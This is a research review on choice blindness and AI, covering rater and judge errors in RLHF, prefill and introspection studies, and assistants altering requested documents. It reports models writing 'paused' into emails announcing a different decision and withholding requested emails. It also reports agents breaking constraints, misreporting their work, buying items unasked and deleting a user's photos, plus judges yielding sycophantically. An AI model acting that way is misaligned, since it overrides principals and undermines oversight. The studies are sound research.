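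Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another received autocomplete suggestions that favoured testing, each about 24 words long, which they could accept by pressing Tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

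In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) reports that people who had used the assistant ended up closer to its position than the group without help, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, which suggests that writing alongside it did more than inform people. But people saw the list before they started, while the suggestions kept appearing as they worked out what to say, so the timing may have mattered too.

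In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's did not. Most people thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and didn't believe it had influenced them. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others afterwards.

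The experimenters did not swap anyone's choice, and participants could see every suggestion before accepting it. Participants may have inferred their opinions from what they had written, as self-perception theory predicts, or they may have found the arguments persuasive. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested text. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to endorsing the AI's sentences, though the suggestions might still have influenced what those people wrote in their own words. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. They also measured only short-term effects.

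### Asking again later

If someone doubts an approval and asks the person again later, a consistent answer doesn't prove that the person originally chose what they approved. In the face experiments, participants who failed to detect a swap picked the substituted face 56 per cent of the time when they chose again. An observer who knew only that they had accepted that face and then chosen it would reasonably infer a stable preference, even though all of these participants had first chosen the other face.

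The same could happen to the investor in Yang's experiment. If reading and sending the letter has made suspension more attractive, an investor who names suspension as their intention may be honestly reporting a preference that the letter created. The investor's answer is then poor evidence of what they wanted beforehand, whether or not the newer preference should count. Asking for reasons doesn't solve this problem and may strengthen the new preference.

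Waiting may help, since the effect on faces had disappeared after about two weeks and the effect on political opinions had shrunk after one week. But people also change their minds for ordinary reasons while they wait, and a later answer isn't enough to tell whether that happened or the effect wore off. The researchers could tell how far people had moved only because they had recorded the first answer before altering anything. A principal's written instruction can provide the same kind of record for whatever it states explicitly.

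## Swapped preferences among people and models who rate AI answers

AI developers also rely on records of what people chose. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. If the chosen answer scores r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the reward model puts the probability of that choice at

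P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

Raters often choose on behalf of someone else. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on raters' choices in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They told raters how to choose, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. A wrong record of a rater's choice therefore misrepresents the developers' wishes as well as the rater's.

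### Fifty raters and 200 swaps

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when their choice is swapped for the other answer. Wu recruited 50 people through the online platform Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of rated conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Participants read the conversation so far, saw the two answers side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better. After ten of the 20 choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. Four of those ten pages showed the answer the participant had rejected.

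Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91 per cent. All 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. Wu estimates that people miss between 86 and 94 per cent of swaps, but that calculation treats the 200 swaps as independent. The range should be wider, because the swaps clearly weren't independent, as those 11 people objected to about 40 per cent of their swaps and everyone else objected to none.

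Wu compares the 91 per cent with the 87 per cent of swaps that went unremarked in the original photograph experiment. But Johansson and colleagues counted any sign at the time that something had gone wrong with the choice, whereas Wu counted only an explicit statement that the answer on the page was not the one selected. If someone wrote only that the answer was inaccurate and unhelpful, Wu counted the swap as missed, even though this may have been why they had rejected that answer.

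The task may also have been harder than ordinary rating. The page did not label the answer as A or B and no longer showed the alternative, so participants had to rely on memory. Wu acknowledges that professional rating platforms often keep both answers in view.

Many of the preferences were probably weak, too. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Wu takes this as a sign that the labels may be unstable. It could also mean that many pairs were hard to choose between or that some participants weren't trying very hard, and either would make the swaps easier to miss.

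Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. Counting these nine and the 11 who had objected, Wu reports that 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of it. The nine may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, or worked it out later. Wu argues that the difference doesn't matter for training, since rating platforms collect only the choice.

### Which answer the reasons described

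One of the prompts asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant picked an answer explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning, that people came to associate it with the Devil, and that the association may have passed to Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information" and cited the line about brightness.

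The chosen answer did not compare Venus with the moon or the sun, so that comparison can't have been the reason for choosing it. The praise is also misplaced, because the praised answer confuses Lucifer with Venus and hardly explains the name.

Most participants did something else. Wu sorted all 200 written reasons by the answer they seemed to describe.

| What the reason described | Swaps | Share | Example |
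|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In more than a third of cases, people described the answer they had chosen even though the other one was in front of them. Wu interprets this as implicit memory, and possibly as a written counterpart of covert detection. A simpler explanation is that these people already had a reason in mind when they clicked, and typed it without reading the page again. In that case, they neither detected the swap nor endorsed the substituted answer. The clear cases of people accepting the substituted answer and arguing for it are the 42 in the third row, about a fifth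 of the swaps.

Comparing each rater's reason with the answer on record may catch more swaps than waiting for raters to complain. This check could have flagged 87 of the 200 swaps in the table (the first two rows), almost five times as many as the participants reported. That is more hopeful than the photograph experiment, where most remarks could have fitted either face. But Wu sorted only the reasons from swap trials, so we don't know how often the check would wrongly question a correct record.

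The sorting is approximate because language models did most of it. Two models looked for explicit objections and agreed on every case, which is unsurprising for such a simple task. Four others decided which answer each reason described, and Wu checked their decisions by hand. Three more then reviewed the reasons that seemed to describe the substituted answer, and 13 of those reasons changed category. The other categories had no such review. Wu accepts that having people check a sample would make the results more reliable.

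### Wrong records and wrong labels

Wu presents the experiment as a challenge to the idea that raters' choices reflect stable preferences, but the swap came after participants had chosen. On a normal platform, the software saves the rater's click and nobody replaces it, so the experiment gives no reason to think that saved clicks are wrong. If anything, the 69 reasons that matched the original choice suggest that many participants had made it for a reason they could still give. The study shows that raters seldom notice when their choice has been recorded wrongly, but it doesn't show that they chose badly.

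Wu mentions a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated answers. Correcting it changed which answer the ratings favoured in nearly half of the examples. People found the error months after the dataset's release, and only by inspecting the data by hand. Wu's result suggests that asking raters to confirm their recorded choices would catch few errors like this, and that a rater's confirmation is weak evidence that the record is right.

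In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used two existing datasets to test whether the choices themselves are reliable, by looking at how consistently people made them. They argue that many ratings are not settled preferences, because people also answer when they have no opinion or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100.

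This evidence bears more directly on real training data than Wu's swaps do. It doesn't show which majority was right, though, and removing people from a small group can change its majority even if those people were no worse than the rest. The result is more worrying because the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't cancel it out.

Wu also examined how wrong labels would affect a reward model by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10 to 50 per cent of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then used a separate set of pairs with unaltered labels to measure the model's accuracy (how often it gave the chosen answer the higher score) and the average margin between the two scores.

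With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and with 30 per cent it lost 4.5. The margin shrank much faster, halving when about 16 per cent of labels were swapped for the smaller model and about 33 per cent for the larger one.

The formula for P explains how this can happen. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. If someone swaps a fifth of the labels at random, A appears to win 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, and the best-fitting difference drops to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The margin has almost halved, but A still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily overlook the damage.

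Random swaps may also understate the damage done by real labelling mistakes, which seem likely to be concentrated among close calls. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but most of it remained after swapping the 30 per cent with the largest margins. However, Wu chose all of these error rates for the experiment, and the 91 per cent from the human study is not an estimate of how many real labels are wrong.

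### Model judges told they chose the other answer

Developers also use language models to rate answers, and Wu tested whether a model would notice a false report of its choice. Wu gave 15 models 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each model picked an answer and explained why, and a second message asked it to elaborate. In one condition, the message calmly named the answer the model had rejected ("Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had picked B). In another, it named the model's actual choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. A control condition named the actual choice and applied no pressure.

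Nine of the 15 models almost always corrected the false report, accepting it at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 had picked B because B at least tried to steer the conversation towards a solution. When told it had preferred A, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant" and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

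The models had an advantage over the human raters because their first reply was still in the conversation. They only had to reread it to correct the message, whereas the people had no record to check. A fairer comparison would let people scroll up to their original choice.

Wu tried to make the models' task harder by having them give only their choice in the first reply, without a written explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false report then rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching instead of genuine self-monitoring, but that is too broad. Acceptance rose reliably in only four of the 15 models, and six still corrected nearly every false report. The choice also remained in the conversation, so even DeepSeek-R1 still had text to match against the report. Perhaps a single letter is easier to dismiss as a mistake than a written explanation.

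Wu also says that models accepted false reports more readily when their original preference was weak. But Wu called a preference "strong" if it agreed with the human label in the dataset and "weak" if it did not, which measures agreement, not strength. In the "weak" cases, the model had picked the answer people rejected, and the false report credited it with the answer people preferred. The models may have accepted these reports more often because the substituted answer was better.

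Open pressure had a much larger effect. Across 13 of the 15 models Wu tested, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. A coding error spoiled this condition for the other two. The result is closer to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. It isn't choice blindness, because the message correctly stated what the model had chosen. Deferring to the user isn't always a mistake when even people hardly agree on which answer is better.

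These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Researchers at Meta tested nine later models as judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and report the results in *Jagged Judges* (2026). The models had to decide, for example, whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it, and then faced ten turns of objections. The most effective scripted objection, a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed between 19 and 71 per cent of verdicts, depending on the task. When another language model tailored its arguments to the conversation, the judges still held about half of their verdicts at the tenth turn. (The headline figure of 62 to 91 per cent changed verdicts apparently counts them differently.)

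Most of the changes moved away from the correct verdict, 56 to 63 per cent of them under scripted objections and 70 per cent with the persuasive model. Chance alone could produce the figures for scripted objections. If a judge is right about 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and then changes its verdicts at random, about 60 per cent of the changes will be for the worse. The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items, and scripted objections changed fewer verdicts on a more typical sample of one task.

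Models seem to give in to users more often when they can't check an answer for themselves. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push a particular answer on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with extended reasoning switched off. The models gave in on 1.3 per cent of easily checked facts, but endorsed the user's position in 77 per cent of conversations about personal choices. On difficult logic puzzles, they gave in 3.5 per cent of the time if they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5 per cent if they could not.

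Most concessions that lasted to the end of the conversation (84 per cent) came at the first push. With maximum reasoning, the two models tested stopped giving in on puzzles. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 44 to 25 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at around 90 per cent. Rating pairs of answers involves both kinds of question, since a judge can check whether an answer gets a date right but not whether its tone is pleasant. More reasoning should therefore make a model judge steadier about accuracy than about taste.

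A judge's explanation may not reveal that a user's suggestion changed its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), nine of 11 leading models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings. But researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the suggestion, which gives them better grounds for saying that it influenced a particular answer.

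### Words put in a model's mouth

All of these tests left the model's own reply in place. Experimenters can mimic the card trick more closely by altering the reply itself, a technique known as *prefilling*. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first collected simple questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's side of the conversation and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

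Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, identified almost none. In a separate test of 14 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 brought up an insertion without being asked. Results depended heavily on the prompt, and with the most favourable version, Opus 4.5 identified 95 per cent of one type of insertion.

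Claude Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion, doing so in 28 per cent of cases when the researchers had inserted a complete earlier reply. A model that prefers indie games can choose them again by answering the question afresh, so returning to the usual preference doesn't show that the model covertly detected the insertion. Sagana and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested people's memory of their ratings.

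*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tend to stick to an answer shown to them as their own. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. This resembles the holiday experiment, in which people came to prefer destinations only if they thought they had chosen them.

It is less clear what a model could be remembering when it says that it did or didn't mean something. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A model that has supposedly thought of a number from 1 to 10 might answer "7" when asked to reveal it, but it may have picked 7 only when it replied. Any explanation for the choice would then be invented afterward.

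One way around this is to change what happens inside the model before it replies, as Jack Lindsey did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025). Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually called it an accident.

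Lindsey then repeated the test after adding the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced reply. The model now tended to claim that it had meant to say the word, and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. (In one case the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it.)

Across 50 combinations of sentences and words, adding the matching pattern made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to call the word an accident. The pattern for a different word served as a control, to rule out an effect of simply disturbing the model. Adding the matching pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect. Lindsey infers that the model used its earlier internal activity to judge whether it had meant the word. This is possible because a language model can draw on the internal results of processing earlier parts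 of a conversation as well as on the words themselves. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The procedure is almost the reverse of a choice-blindness experiment. Johansson and colleagues changed the outcome and left people's intentions alone, while Lindsey kept the outcome the same and changed the trace of what the model had been about to say. "Intention" is too strong a word for that trace, which may be only a prediction of the next word. But it functions like a comparator's goal, because the model accepts an outcome as its own if it matches the trace and disowns it otherwise.

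A later study, *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), suggests that this comparison happens only when someone asks for it. The researchers asked the open model Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they wrote the first words of its answer themselves, "Haggis is". When they asked the model whether someone else had written that opening, it usually said yes. They then replaced the stored results of processing the original request with those from a request to describe haggis. Before the replacement, the probability of reporting an inserted opening was between 56 and 99 per cent across five topics. Afterwards, it was below 1 per cent for four topics and 16 per cent for the fifth.

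The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict. The model had apparently not decided on a verdict while writing about haggis, although it had the information to do so. Interviews by Petitmengin and colleagues suggest something similar happens in people.

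## Accepting AI work that departs from the instruction

Raters usually judge answers to somebody else's request, but a principal wrote the instruction and so should be better placed to notice when the result departs from it. Yang's startup investment experiment tests this more directly than experiments that swap photographs, because participants had to decide whether to send a letter they had asked for in words.

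Yang recruited 360 adults in the United States through Prolific and paid them $3 each for about 15 minutes. Participants first chose and ranked three reasons for supporting the startup, then worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to six potential investors and sent it. When the lead backer pulled out, all 360 chose to withdraw completely and signed the statement saying so. That everyone made the same choice suggests the scenario steered them strongly, so their signatures may overstate how firmly they intended to withdraw.

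When participants asked for the cancellation letter, the assistant followed one of six scripts. In the first, it wrote the letter. In four others, it withheld the letter and questioned the decision or offered its opinion, but wrote a correct letter as soon as the participant repeated the instruction. The sixth script was *artifact substitution*, in which an AI delivers the kind of document requested but writes a different decision into it, as with the unmarked suspension letter.

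| What the assistant did | People | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Later said they intended suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 60 | 88.3% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Cited the participant's main reason for investing | 62 | 46.8% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 60 | 55.0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view | 61 | 60.7% | 0% | 57.4% |
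| Openly resisted | 57 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| Substituted a suspension letter | 60 | 11.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

In the substitution group, 45 people sent the suspension letter, seven sent a true cancellation and eight sent nothing. Altogether, 52 of the 60 sent a letter, compared with 53 of the 60 whose assistant had obeyed. A company that counted only completed tasks would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants.

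### Overlooking, persuasion and indifference

Yang's data can't show whether the people who sent the suspension letter overlooked the change, came to prefer suspension or didn't care which letter went out, but the data do narrow the possibilities somewhat.

The seven people who sent a true cancellation must have noticed. Participants couldn't edit the letter, only send it, hold it or ask for changes, and the script produced a cancellation letter only if they said it should announce an exit. Anyone who asked for a different tone got a tidier suspension letter. The eight who sent nothing may have noticed too, but seven people with the correct letter also sent nothing, so most of the eight may have had second thoughts instead.

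Persuasion explains part of the result. After the exchange, 42 people in the substitution group said they intended suspension, compared with 26 in the group with the obedient assistant. Yang assigned people to the groups at random, so the substituted letter probably changed the answers of about 16 people. The other 26 or so would have moved to suspension anyway, perhaps because they had spent the first part of the session arguing for the investment. The 34 people who sent the suspension letter and then named suspension are therefore a mixture, and some of them may have worked out their intention from the letter they had just sent. (Whether a change of mind prompted by the letter is a legitimate one is a separate question.)

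The other 11 people who sent the suspension letter still named cancellation as their final intention. Only 18 people in the whole group did so, so most of those who kept their stated intention had sent a letter that contradicted it. These 11 look like clear cases of overlooking the contradiction or being indifferent to it.

However, the group with the obedient assistant makes those 11 cases harder to interpret. In that group, 53 people sent a cancellation letter, seven sent nothing, and 26 afterwards said they intended suspension. Even if all seven who sent nothing were among the 26, at least 19 people contradicted the cancellation letter they had sent. That is at least 36 per cent of the senders, against 24 per cent (11 of 45) who contradicted the suspension letter. So people often contradicted a letter that did exactly what they had asked. Some may have changed their minds after sending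 it, while others may have answered carelessly or thought the question was about what they would do if the startup found new funding.

Indifference is hard to rule out when the money is imaginary and participants are paid the same whichever letter goes out. Yang excluded another 125 people who were recruited during a technical incident and finished unusually fast. Including them barely changes the share who sent a true cancellation (11.2 per cent instead of 11.7), so the exclusions didn't produce the main result. Judging by the totals, 20 of them were in the substitution group and two of those sent a true cancellation, about the same proportion as everyone else. This could mean that the main participants read the letter little more carefully than people who were rushing, though 20 people are too few to rely on.

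Participants sent far fewer letters when the assistant openly questioned them, which is some evidence that they weren't just approving whatever came up. But those participants also had to repeat their instruction before they got a letter, and some may not have bothered.

Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the assistant had questioned their decision and tried to change their mind. The assistant that substituted the letter scored 2.6 and 2.4, about the same as the obedient one (2.5 and 2.6), while the four that spoke up scored between 3.9 and 5.0. The best explanation is that participants overlooked the substitution, although some may have noticed and kept quiet, as in the Tübingen experiments. Overlooking it was probably common, but the data don't show how common. Asking participants what the letter said right after they sent it would have helped.

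### Changes that real models make

Because Yang scripted the assistant, the experiment can't show whether real assistants make such substitutions. Yang tested this separately with six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a document that went against the direction of the conversation. For example, after defending the removal, the executive asked for an email offering Alex the job back.

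The models delivered 197 documents for 270 requests, and 71 of them (36 per cent) contained changes that nobody had requested. Most of these changes softened the message without changing the decision. DeepSeek V4-Pro changed 28 of its 29 letters to Alex, almost always by adding an apology, self-blame or other conciliatory language. Two language models classified the changes and agreed on 167 documents, and Yang decided the other 30.

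An added apology departs from the executive's prior intention only if the executive had already decided whether to apologise. The 36 per cent figure therefore measures unrequested changes, not failures to do what the executive intended.

A second scenario came closer to the suspension letter. A founder discussed taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote that email nine times and refused or withheld it 45 times. The other 36 times, they wrote that the plan was only paused or delayed. GPT-5.4 did this in 13 of its 15 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced an email at all.

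Yang deliberately made the history conflict with the instruction in both conversations, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They do show that the substitution in the human experiment was plausible for models available in 2026.

Records of actual use contain plenty of departures too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38 per cent of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27 per cent, and misreported its own work in 23 per cent. (An episode could belong to more than one category.)

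Those are the departures that somebody caught and complained about. Developers who quietly accept or fix unwanted code leave no trace in the logs, so the study can't provide a detection rate like those from choice-blindness experiments.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 publicly documented incidents. In 261 of them, the AI went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. In 152 incidents, an error went unnoticed until it had affected people or later steps. We can't infer from these counts how common either problem is, because incidents reach public databases only if someone discovers them and thinks them worth reporting.

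### Approval when the task has failed

If people often approve work without checking it against what they wanted, their approval should be a poor guide to whether the work succeeded. Several recent studies report such a gap between approval and success, but the approval often came from people or models that hadn't assigned the work.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used simulated customer service conversations for a shop and an airline. A language model played the customer and other models played the agent. An automatic check, based mainly on the company's records, determined whether the agent had done what the customer needed. Three lay people who had taken no part in the conversations rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7.

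The three raters gave 40 of the 150 conversations an average satisfaction score of at least 5. The agent had failed in 23 of those 40 (57.5 per cent) and in 57.3 per cent of all 150, so a high score did not help predict success. The raters' scores for clarity, respect and helpfulness were hardly more informative.

This is weaker evidence about principals than it first appears. The raters were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and were warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. They also saw only the conversation. In one case a customer wanted all their pending T-shirt orders changed, and the agent said it had done so, although it had left one order untouched. Even the most careful reader couldn't have discovered this from the transcript. The result is a reason for companies not to choose between agents by how pleasant their conversations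 seem, but it doesn't show that customers can't recognise a failed task when they can see it.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models act as judges. On a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, one judge could see the agent's actions and was told to put company policy and the customer's problem first. Of the conversations it accepted, 20 per cent had failed, compared with 40 per cent of all conversations. A judge that saw only the conversation and rated how it felt did hardly better than chance at telling successes from failures. The judges differed in both what they saw and what they had to assess, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered more.

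*GAUGE* also includes human ratings of mathematics tutoring, where raters could see the answer. Of 31 conversations that scored at least 8 out of 10, 12 were mathematically wrong. In one, the problem involved 11 players who each passed a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player made 30 passes, but then praised a total of 165 instead of 330. The conversation scored 10 out of 10. However, someone who needs a tutor may not be able to spot such an error, whereas the investor needed no special knowledge to tell suspension from cancellation.

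In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users judge the work done for them. GPT-5.6-terra played 44 characters, such as a retiree or a manager with a deadline. It rewrote each standard task in the character's words, answered the agent's questions and rated the outcome. Nine other models served as the agents and did the tasks in a web browser.

Some tasks required the agent to change something on a website, for instance by sending an email or placing an order. When the agent delivered its final report, the simulated users judged 56 per cent of 800 failed attempts at such tasks complete. After seeing what had changed on the site, they judged only 27 per cent complete. This suggests that seeing the outcome corrects many mistaken approvals, at least when the user is a language model, which can be relied on to process everything it is shown, whereas a busy person might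 skim it.

Some of the approvals weren't mistaken. Li and colleagues measured success against the original task, which the agent never saw. One simulated user, a retiree hiring someone on a freelance site, wanted to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so the automatic check recorded a failure, but the retiree gave it five out of five. Of 343 website tasks on which a simulated user's request scored worse than the original wording, 138 involved a correct stop like this one. Among the other 205, simulated users judged 55 per cent of the tasks done when the agent's final report was misleading and 41 per cent when it was not.

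Disapproval was also an imperfect guide. When an agent fully completed the original task for one of the characters, the simulated user still gave a score of three or less about a quarter of the time.

In Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people rated assistants they had used. One group of 200 discussed policy questions, and another of 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants whose assistant was instructed to put accuracy before agreement found it less respectful and less satisfying than other participants found the standard or flattering versions. Yet in a separate test where a user pressed for wrong answers, the accuracy-first assistant was correct 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the standard assistant and 9 per cent for the most flattering one. Because that test used different conversations, participants may not have been approving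 errors they could see. They probably disliked the manner of an assistant that disagrees. The quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between assistants.

Of these studies, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an investor approving a letter. In the main experiment, 1,501 people in Britain rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. An AI then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's paragraph, and the person had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

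Readers who didn't know which version they were reading judged the writers to be somewhat more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8) when they read the AI's version. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make their views look more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues cut this exaggeration by more than half, writers preferred the AI's version for 49 per cent of paragraphs, down from 59 per cent, perhaps because the text also became less clear and confident.

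Writers who approved these paragraphs may have judged their own views correctly, because the study measures distortion against the impression their own paragraphs made. If somebody holds a strong opinion but expresses it weakly, an AI version that conveys its full strength counts as a distortion. A shift of a few points is also much harder to notice than the difference between cancelling and suspending an investment. But the result does show that people asked to correct a text until it matches their view make few corrections, even when they have just written that view down themselves.

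### How delegated work differs from a laboratory swap

Participants in a choice-blindness experiment have just seen both options and picked one, but a principal often hasn't seen any version of what they asked for. The investor could compare the suspension letter only with the request, because the cancellation letter didn't exist. Someone reviewing a document can easily judge whether it is good and forget to ask whether it is the one requested, particularly when there is no other document to compare it with. The raters in Wu's experiment faced a similar difficulty when the page stopped showing the second answer.

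Instructions can also leave out something important, which is how Tang and colleagues explain 44 per cent of the misread requests. One agent, asked to add pagination, built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted numbered pages. A developer who hadn't considered the difference might well accept the scrolling version. Vague instructions therefore make departures easier to accept, but also make it less clear that anything has gone wrong.

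Length probably matters as well, because people can take in a face at a glance, whereas a long report may look right on every page and still contain one invented source. Wang and colleagues found that when people were involved at each step, undetected errors were mostly in finished work that looked correct. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to the Australian government with invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm found after publication. When an agent works alone for many steps, the person who gave the instruction may have nothing to inspect until the damage is done. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

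Laboratory swaps are also arbitrary in a way that an AI's departures are not. The experimenter hands over a face only because the participant rejected it, while a model produces what seems to fit the conversation, such as a pause for a founder who has just spent ten rounds planning to go public. The principal is therefore likely to get something they could believe they meant, and sometimes something they would have preferred if they had thought of it.

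Other features of delegated work should make departures easier to catch. The instruction usually remains on the screen, the principal can take as long as they like to check the work, and they may have to live with the result. Unlimited viewing time did help people catch swapped photographs in the original experiment. Developers can also run the code. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users pushed back against the output of coding agents in 41 per cent of turns, and only 44 per cent of the code the agents wrote survived into the final version. People object to swapped jam less often than that. But much of the pushback against coding agents must concern faults that are obvious once the program runs, and developers may also discard code because their plans have changed.

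High stakes don't guarantee careful reading, as the Deloitte case shows, but they may help. Röttger and colleagues caution that people with more to lose might check and edit more than their participants did. The laboratory evidence on this is limited, since the promise of a free jar of jam is a much weaker incentive than the risk of sending the wrong legal letter.

Most users also know that AI makes mistakes, whereas participants in an experiment tend to trust the researcher. But this general knowledge may not be enough. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues showed a notice before editing and again before the final choice. Some versions warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but no version reliably changed how often people edited the text or preferred the AI's version. Users can also feel sure they are in control. One participant in *Reactive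 Writers* (2026), an interview study of people writing with an AI, said, "If there was something that I didn't agree with, I wouldn't accept it." Most people in the photograph experiment who had missed every swap were also sure they would notice one.

Seeing an error first-hand is likely to have more effect, as it did for the students who watched a researcher fail to fix a computer. Long stretches without errors may undo that effect. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months. On his last trip, he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes Autopilot was engaged, despite repeated warnings.

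Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any important departure outside the document and get explicit approval for it, for example by showing how the draft's decision differs from the requested one. This would supply the comparison that people seem not to make for themselves. But interruptions can make people less likely to finish the task. When the assistant merely asked whether participants wanted to hear its view before it wrote anything, only 61 per cent sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent when it wrote the letter straight away. Yang therefore suggests keeping such pauses for decisions important enough to justify them. Disclosure also can't protect people when the assistant has misunderstood the instruction, because it won't detect that its draft departs from what they asked for.

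## Which intention counts, the one before or the one after

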